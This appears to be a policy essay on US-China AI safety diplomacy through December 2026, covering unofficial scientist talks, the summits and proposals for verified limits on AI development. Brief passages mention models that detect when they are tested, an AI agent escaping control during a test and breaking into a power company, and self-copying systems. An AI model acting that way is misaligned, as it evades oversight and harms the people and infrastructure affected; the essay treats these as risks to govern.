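OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The *Financial Times* made the meetings public in January 2024, although governments already knew about them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that usually works on armed conflicts, led the talks. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions (The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology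 Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*). ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Google DeepMind did not attend, though Google DeepMind received a briefing, DailyAI reported.

American companies but no Chinese ones attended the Geneva talks, and Chinese companies but no American ones attended the talks in Beijing five months later. Larger groups from both countries' companies have met in Singapore, whose government hosted a scientific exchange on AI safety in April 2025. Researchers from the main American companies and from Chinese institutions attended. The exchange produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for research on how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones, and control them after release.

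A second exchange followed in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) listed more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft on the American side and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group on the Chinese side. The contributors added a fourth priority, preparing society for AI failures and misuse. They also asked for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems.

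All of them contributed as individuals, and the Consensus says it is "not a policy document". Casper and Mindermann argued that agreeing on research and sharing many of the findings does little or no harm to participants' competitive positions. This probably explains why so many companies were willing to come, since none had to promise to build anything more slowly. The same contributors acknowledged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't help much unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Agreeing on research doesn't solve the harder problem of creating those incentives.

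No company has publicly refused to join such talks in 2026, but organisers have noticed some reluctance. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that helped to organise the Singapore exchange, told Chen in May that it had become "increasingly difficult" to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China. Less than a week later, researchers from American companies were in Singapore. Companies may be happy to send researchers to a neutral country while their executives avoid direct contact with Beijing. Some senior people have instead supported public appeals, such as the call for binding international red lines backed by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI (CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*).

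When American executives called for a worldwide slowdown that September, the idea was poorly received in China, NPR reported. One reason may be a difference in priorities that NPR described in its account of Track II. American participants tend to worry about cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese participants think more about the stability of their government and making their own hardware. A proposal from companies that also supported chip controls was unlikely to reassure them about hardware.

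### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters of these talks often compare them to the Pugwash Conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. About 30 scientists met two years later in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the meetings continued for decades. Gardels credited them with influencing the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, as well as the 1963 nuclear test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

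The comparison supports unofficial talks, but less strongly than Gardels suggests. He co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, and it is difficult to separate the scientists' influence on the test ban from other influences. The ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which gave both governments their own strong reason to negotiate.

Pugwash does provide an answer to the common objection that Chinese participants are too close to their government for the talks to be worthwhile. Guest and colleagues pointed out that Soviet scientists were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. That may have limited what the Soviets could say, but it also gave them a better chance of being heard in Moscow.

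But the test ban came six years after the first conference, the Non-Proliferation Treaty 11 years after and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty 15. IDAIS is three years old. If Amodei is right about how soon powerful AI will arrive, scientists' ideas will have to spread through governments faster than they did in the Cold War.

Nuclear weapons also belonged to governments, so scientists had to persuade government officials. Private companies, however, build the most capable AI systems and decide from day to day how fast to develop them. Including a few Anthropic or Zhipu employees may therefore matter more than including another eminent professor, provided the employees can persuade the people who run their companies.

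### Whether the talks give Beijing a platform

Critics worry that China can use safety talks to look responsible without restraining itself. It does use official events this way. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* described Chinese officials and executives at one gathering pitching open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries, implying that China was a more reliable partner than the United States.

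A closed meeting of scientists is a poor platform because few people see it. IDAIS publishes its statements, and two of its five meetings took place in China, so Beijing can get some credit from them, but in return its officials had to listen to foreign scientists explain why advanced AI might escape human control. Some Chinese participants say the same to other audiences. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough (MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)). This suggests that Zeng's concern isn't a performance for the dialogues, though it doesn't show what Xi thinks.

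American participants also learn about China's AI work from these talks. Former US officials said the same of government talks, which they argued offer insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thought that a conversation often shows whether the other side has seriously considered a risk. For example, an American who hears that a Chinese laboratory tests for dangerous biological knowledge can ask how it does so, and a vague answer may indicate that the laboratory has not given the risk much thought.

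A more serious risk is that the talks help a rival build better AI. Guest and colleagues warned that technical insights might leak, and advised organisers to keep the discussion conceptual. Sheehan would accept a small leak for a large gain in safety. For example, if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. His view seems right if the main danger is an accident that crosses borders, but someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead would find it harder to accept.

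The talks can also harm participants. Guest and colleagues warned that Americans who attend may appear to be dealing improperly with an adversary, and officials may resent what they see as private foreign policy. Inviting people from other countries makes this less likely, which is one advantage of meeting in Singapore.

Unofficial talks bind nobody, so a Chinese scientist's signature gives the United States no assurance about what China will do. Sheehan's test has the same limit, because officials may understand a risk very well and still take it.

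## What the US and Chinese governments have agreed

The two governments have put far less in writing than the scientists proposed. Between May 2024 and early December 2026 they declared that humans should control nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI and promised to open a channel for AI incidents. The official text on each is only a sentence or two long. Officials have described further understandings in interviews, but a government can easily deny or reinterpret such remarks.

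### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese officials wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wrote that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because of the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

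Chhabra later joined Anthropic, and this experience probably contributed to the pessimism about China in his 2025 Senate testimony. But one meeting between badly matched delegations is weak evidence about whether China would accept limits on AI. Beijing may have chosen its delegation because it cared little about extreme risks, or because it thought the United States should first discuss its restrictions on China's chip supply.

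### Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024

Six months later Biden and Xi each declared that humans must control any decision to launch nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each government had its own reasons to keep the decision in human hands, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so.

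The two presidents' statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons is fairly reliable, because a leader who let software launch them would give up his own authority over them. He has good reason to keep humans in charge whatever his rival does. The statement is a poor model for an agreement to slow AI development, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind, and its willingness to do so is likely to depend on what the other country does. The statement does show that the two presidents can agree on something about AI within months of a failed round of talks.

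### Beijing, May 2026

Official talks on AI then lapsed until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April. The model is so good at finding software flaws that it could threaten banks and power grids in both countries. A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to it, and Amodei refused.

The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" of best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to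 an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Talks were therefore the only outcome on AI that both governments had acknowledged.

American experts disagreed that summer about how much to expect from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the issue under Biden, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the governments could set up a way to manage crises and define red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both ideas too ambitious. They recommended regular meetings where specialists would compare methods of testing models, without bargaining or discussing export controls.

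Washington also had no domestic limits to offer as its side of an agreement. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. American officials therefore could not use the scheme to promise Beijing that American companies would hold back.

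### The September dialogue

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI discussion in one sentence. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry later called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Some headlines left out the mechanism, which made it sound as if the governments had never discussed AI before.

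Putting trade officials in charge has some advantages, since they are senior and meet often (this was their eighth round). But AI then shares the agenda with tariffs and investment, so either government can more easily delay safety work until it gets something else it wants. The Geneva talks had already gone wrong partly because trade concerns took over the discussion.

Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. On the morning of the main meetings, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi sounded more open to regulation in his remarks at the White House, where he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" (The Business Times'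 *‘Under human control’* (2026)), but neither he nor Trump proposed a specific limit.

The visit produced the first written AI commitments between the two governments since 2024. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese version in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh item. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which match closely. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents.

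The two texts differ only slightly. Washington expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

### What the incident channel could do

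Bessent had made the incident channel a priority in the meetings before the summit. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", the direct link Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident, and the agent breaks into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese engineers see an attack coming from American servers and cannot tell whether the US government ordered it. If an American official calls within the hour, explains what happened and says how to block the agent, the Chinese government is less likely to retaliate.

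The call would help only if the company had already told its own government. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, even though a government that had ordered the attack might give the same one. The channel would therefore work better if the two governments agreed in advance on what evidence to provide. Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

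MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that a crisis mechanism with defined red lines was more than anyone could reasonably hope for from the next phase of talks. Two months later the governments agreed to something similar, but without the red lines. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted analysts who thought such working arrangements might make relations more durable.

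A hotline is worth having because it makes an AI accident less likely to start a conflict, but it does not slow companies' development of AI models.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but the Chinese account lists no new commitment on AI and does not mention the exchange of views that both governments had scheduled for that month.

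On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that some of AI's harmful elements need careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report, states that the leaders agreed to establish guardrails but does not specify them.

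Bessent reported the most specific promise the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, but Xinhua's account of the meeting leaves it out.

Bessent also described the promise in two ways that differ greatly in practice. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which would cover a ship's automatic gun firing at an incoming missile, even though nobody has time to approve each shot. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Under that version, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep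 humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

This promise would be harder to keep than the nuclear one. In a fast battle, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to cheat if it suspects the other of cheating. The US could at least put its own side of the promise in writing. In June, Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. If the updated directive publicly defined human involvement, China could compare that definition with its own practice.

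Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. Like Amodei, he wanted narrow cooperation on safety alongside continued limits on chips.

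### What Beijing says it wants

China says publicly that all countries should write the rules for AI together. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement at the 2026 conference, Tanner and colleagues reported. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

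Chinese officials describe the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate more on innovation, so it might not police dangerous models. Most prospective members may want that focus on innovation. In the consultations for the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held that July, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

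The United States has built a separate group of partners through its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths and had 24 signatories by the summer. The US government sent working-level officials to the UN dialogue and has never accepted China's argument that export controls on chips unfairly constrain Chinese companies. MacCarthy and Schonander also warned that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Almost all of China's models are open source, and China relies on this to spread them at home and abroad.

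At home, China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a service that could sway opinion. Much of this regulation concerns politics, since the same rules forbid output that undermines state power. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. They therefore don't prevent a laboratory from using an unreleased model to build a stronger one, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

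### How far to believe it

China has given up very little in its offers so far. Any government can endorse human control of AI without changing what its companies do, and Beijing has not publicly offered to slow its own developers. The Chinese leadership at first criticised deliberately restricting AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com, and softened its tone only around the September summit. Leading a global organisation would give China influence over the member countries, whether or not the organisation made AI safer. Beijing also wants cheaper access to advanced chips, which would speed up Chinese AI development.

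There is also evidence that Beijing means some of what it says. It confirmed the dialogue in May, although the White House fact sheet had not mentioned AI, and in September it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). Its domestic rules show it is willing to make AI companies wait for approval. Singer thought a serious conversation about extreme risks had become possible partly because Chinese researchers had started testing for them.

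A UN scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A country that far behind could gain from limits that stop the leader from pulling away, so China's interest in an agreement may well be sincere. But China would also gain from talks that slowed only the United States. The obvious way for Americans to tell the difference is to propose something that would burden both countries, such as inspections of their largest data centres, and see whether China accepts.

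### Talks without a limit on development

By early December 2026 the two governments had a forum for discussing AI, but they had not agreed to limit how fast or how far either country could develop it. The only promises that restricted either government were about who decides to use a weapon, not the capabilities of AI systems.

The US and Chinese governments make precise commitments when both want them. The September summit produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and, according to the White House, a Chinese promise to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal. On AI, the two governments promised to exchange views. This commitment is less precise partly because progress in AI is harder to measure than coal imports. The reason is also political, since Trump said before the summit that he wanted no new guardrails.

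A developer could therefore truthfully say in December 2026 that no agreement to slow down existed. No published account of these meetings describes China turning down an American offer of mutual limits, so the developer could not cite a Chinese refusal. It is not known whether Beijing would have accepted such an offer.

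## Proposals for a verified agreement, and the part a lead plays in them

Several groups have proposed terms for an American offer of mutual limits. Their plans differ most in what happens to the American lead, which largely determines which government would find each plan hard to sign.

### How one country could check another

Most of the plans limit or track computing power, because it is easier to measure than ideas. The chips behind a frontier model fill enormous buildings and can use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country uses its declared data centres only as it says, and that it has no undeclared ones.

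IFP describes several ways to check a declared data centre without exposing a company's secrets. A meter could record power use, which gives clues about whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. A trusted AI system could read confidential records, report only whether the company had kept to the agreement, and then erase its memory. Inspectors could re-run a small random sample of the data centre's work and compare the results. If 1% of the work broke the rules, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching some of it, provided the sample was drawn from a complete list of the work.

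None of these methods is mature, and by IFP's count barely 50 people work on them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions but still concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years with serious effort. Until then, they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. They could therefore verify a complete halt more easily than a moderate limit, and IFP warns that "pacing" could end up meaning a pause.

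A few years is also much longer than the American lead of seven or eight months, so the United States could not stop by itself, wait for the methods to mature, and still be ahead.

### Plan A

The most detailed plan, called Plan A, would have the United States give up its lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a US-China agreement delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040.

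Plan A would ban the very fast progress that could follow once AI systems take over AI research. Companies would keep training models up to a ceiling on capability, and the two governments would raise the ceiling together. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the best human experts, and use systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

The two countries would start by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each country could send auditors. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that the planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips this way, and think the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. *AI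 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 99% for the share of relevant computing power in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The planners calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. This is one reason they want the agreement to finish its work within a decade or two. But the same percentage of missing chips would leave China less secure than the United States. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, as IFP estimates, 1.5% of American compute would equal 15% of China's total. China would therefore need a much more thorough search than the United States would.

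Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. That would help outsiders spot dangerous practices and let Chinese developers catch up, which the planners want. It would also give any secret project the newest methods.

Plan A needs an American lead at the start. The planners expect China to sign because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for China. Kokotajlo compares this with nuclear non-proliferation, in which the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks the leader has even more reason to do so with AI, because a country's own AI systems could turn on it, unlike its warheads. He and his colleagues put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at only 5% to 20%.

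### What happens if Plan A fails

Factories would keep making chips during a long slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed after several years, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this danger matters most to people who are fairly optimistic. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is 99% likely to kill everyone loses little if it arrives faster, but someone who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual, could find the agreement had made things much worse.

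Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the other's new compute. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where each could disable the other's without attacking its homeland. American chips could also require regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If either country broke the agreement, both would return to roughly the compute they had when they signed.

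The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan includes no way to settle disagreements, although it explains how to destroy data centres. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi gives in. The plan doesn't specify what should happen if he refuses.

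Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. But experts will disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous, so a government could use an alleged breach as a pretext for damaging its rival's economy. The country that depended less on AI would lose less from the destruction and might be tempted to start it.

One of Plan A's planners replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present race. That may be true, but governments would still be reluctant to sign, because they would be accepting a definite new vulnerability in return for protection against a danger that many officials doubt. Smaller penalties, such as closing one data centre for a month, would make the plan easier to accept, but would not resolve the disagreement about the training method.

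### A complete halt, or a threat of sabotage

One published draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until it can continue safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in a training run and restrict dangerous AI research, but people could still use today's safe applications. Members would track chips and verify how they were used. If a country broke the treaty, the others would have to punish it or start training again themselves.

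A halt would allow an American lead but make little use of it. The best American models would stay ahead at first, but they would stop improving, and Chinese developers might catch up by working below the cap. Both countries would give up more capable AI for as long as the treaty lasted. American companies would probably be affected first, because they are closer to building it.

Other proposals need no agreement. Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war, published *Superintelligence Strategy* later in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the paper describes a form of deterrence in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to prevent any one of them from dominating AI. Supporters argue that this deterrence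 already exists.

Each country would rely on its own spies to detect a rival's bid for dominance, and would respond to one with sabotage. The paper suggests making this safer by building data centres far from cities, making them easier for rivals to observe, and stating clearly how each country would escalate. A country could keep a small lead under this arrangement, but a decisive lead would invite an attack.

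Critics doubt that spies could see enough, and worry that nobody knows which projects would justify sabotage or how the victim would respond. Plan A would give each country a similar power to wreck the other's AI projects, but with the other's consent and in places chosen to avoid a war.

### Red lines, and preparing for an agreement

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would hardly affect the American lead, because it asks governments to forbid particular uses and behaviours of AI. Its signatories include OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

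The campaign leaves the choice of red lines open. Its examples include AI control over nuclear launches, mass surveillance, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and systems that can copy themselves without permission. National regulators would license and audit developers under a treaty, and an independent body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. Companies that broke the rules would face severe penalties at home, but those penalties would not apply to a government that secretly broke the treaty. Both countries would formally give up the same things, although a real ban on mass surveillance would require Beijing to give up more in practice.

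The campaign wanted an agreement in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December the United States and China had agreed on only one of its examples, human control of nuclear weapons, and they did so in 2024, before the campaign began. The campaign's list of next steps was much less ambitious than its deadline. It hoped that by the end of the year a UN resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would start them.

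IFP thinks it is too early to commit to limits but wants the United States to be able to verify them. It recommends a consortium of government and industry to develop verification methods and build one fully verifiable data centre. Teams would also make mock agreements, and could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres. IFP cites as a precedent Project Vela, an American research programme that developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban.

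Work on verification would be useful even if the United States won the race. If an American company built a dangerous system first, Washington would still need to know whether China was building one too. Leicht and Singer (2026) warned in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI, which is a good reason to start this work early.

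Unlike Kokotajlo, IFP wants to lengthen the lead to gain time and leverage. It estimates that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American compute advantage from about 10 times to well over 100 times, but that this would add only several months to the lead. It cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven more months. IFP thinks the lead might exceed two years in the best case.

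| Proposal | What it limits | How others check | After a breach | What each country gives up | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Runaway self-improvement and models above a shared ceiling | Joint chip control, auditors in data centres | New data centres destroyed | The US gives up its lead; both give up secrecy and sole control of new data centres | Needed at first, then given up |
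| Draft treaty | Large training runs and dangerous research | Chip tracking, checks on chip use | Others punish the breach or resume training | Both give up more capable AI during the halt | Tolerated |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Bids for dominance | Each country's own intelligence | Sabotage | Both give up the security of their largest AI projects | Tolerated if small |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Particular uses and behaviours | National audits, an international body | National penalties for companies | Both give up the forbidden uses | Tolerated |
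| IFP's preparations | Nothing yet | Methods still to be developed | No penalty yet | The US gives up money and staff time; China gives up nothing | Lengthened |

### What each government would refuse

An agreement can slow both countries equally and still favour one of them. If both halve their speed, Chinese developers who are eight months behind will need 16 months to reach the present American level, so the lead doubles in length. If both instead stop at a shared ceiling, American companies reach it first and wait, and Chinese developers catch up about eight months later.

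Beijing would probably reject the half-speed version. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Washington would find the ceiling just as hard to accept. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that might attract China to Plan A are the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. He adds that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing "less like arms control than technologically enforced containment".

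The problem is worse because a government that expects to win has little reason to accept a tie. Plan A depends on China believing that it is losing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that it will, since China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, and may not think that being eight months behind in AI matters. The planner who replied accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but pointed out that the United States would then have more. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had already argued, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, that China's progress made collaboration the rational choice for Washington.

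A long US lead makes China more interested in a deal and the United States less interested. Both countries are likely to want a deal only if neither is confident of winning the AI race, or if both fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other.

Chinese officials may also distrust the Cold War example that Americans like to use. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts its writer's meeting with Communist Party advisers in Beijing. When the writer reminded one counterpart how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This was one person's remark, but a Chinese official would understandably not want China to be in the Soviet Union's position.

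A compromise might set a shared ceiling on how capable models can be without equalizing compute. Chinese models could then become as capable as American ones, while the United States kept ten times as many chips and could run ten times as many copies. Both governments would dislike parts of this, but it avoids the outcomes each would most firmly refuse: permanently weaker models for China, and the loss of its whole advantage for the United States.

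Salib thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China with "throttling", by restricting trade, to get a deal that slows both countries. The United States would give up the prospect of a permanent lead, and China would accept limits of its own to escape the restrictions. The deal would also need some of the checks described above to show whether China was complying, but the United States could use the same restrictions to punish a breach.

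A threat makes the consequences of refusing a deal worse without making the deal more attractive, and China can make threats of its own. In *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, Triolo describes Beijing's countermeasures in critical minerals and rare earths as part of a "mutual leverage". In October 2025 the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China paused its limits on rare earth exports in return, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). The exchange mostly restored the status quo. American pressure could bring China to a negotiation, but probably not to one in which only China made concessions.

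### Chips for safety promises

The United States could also offer China an incentive, most obviously chips. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues against trading them for safety promises. China could abandon its promises in a day and still use the chips to train models for years. More chips would also speed up Chinese AI development, which would work against a slowdown.

These are good reasons not to sell chips in return for promises, but they apply less to chips that the United States could take back. An American cloud company that rents computing power to a Chinese developer can cut off access, and chips in an inspected data centre are harder to misuse than chips in a secret one. The United States could grant access in stages as inspectors confirmed each step. But China would have to keep relying on American suppliers, after spending years trying to end that reliance.

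It is also unclear how much China would concede in exchange for the chips that Washington is willing to sell. In December 2025 Trump announced licences for Nvidia's H200, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called the sale a "complete own goal" that would triple the AI computing power China added the following year. But AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* reported, citing Reuters, that Chinese companies had followed Beijing's guidance and held off completing their purchases. This suggests that second-tier chips would not win a large concession, though it doesn't prove that Beijing had lost interest, because American security requirements were part of the reason for the delay.

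People disagree about how much the controls matter largely because they disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that if superintelligence is not imminent, the controls mainly shut American suppliers out of a huge market and help Chinese chipmakers replace them. Someone who believes this would see little loss in trading the controls away, but would also have less reason to want a safety agreement in return. The people who most want an agreement tend to think the controls are too important to give up.

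### Whether the controls are a bargaining chip

A government can bargain with export controls by offering to lift existing ones, or by threatening new ones and then holding back. In both cases, its decision to lift or hold back must depend on what China does.

The most prominent advocates of the controls rarely ask for that. Anthropic wrote in May that America's task is largely "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". In November, Amodei still wanted to keep the controls in place, and he would deny China the benefits he offers to coalition members as long as it uses AI for repression. IFP wants Congress to write the restrictions on the most advanced chips into law, which would make them harder for a president to trade away.

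So China could not get the controls, as these advocates describe them, lifted by agreeing to slow down. The controls could still help bring about an agreement. If they make China expect to fall further behind, a deal that stops the gap from growing becomes more attractive to it, even if every control stays in place. In that deal, the United States would be offering to slow its own AI development.

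That strategy is coherent, but it requires Washington to offer a real slowdown and probably to let China catch up to some shared limit. The dominance argument rules out letting China catch up. In December, Amodei conditionally supported a global pause but left open whether Chinese developers could catch up during it.

The threat of tighter controls works only until Washington carries it out. In November 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Chinese developers from renting restricted American chips in overseas data centres. It issued the rule days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. The rule may well be justified as a way to protect the lead, but once it was in force, American negotiators could use it as leverage only by offering to relax it.

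In the October 2025 exchange, the American government traded an export control for rare earths, which shows that it will trade controls when it wants something badly enough, whatever the advocates say. Export controls are therefore a bargaining chip, though they would be a weaker one if Congress adopted IFP's advice.

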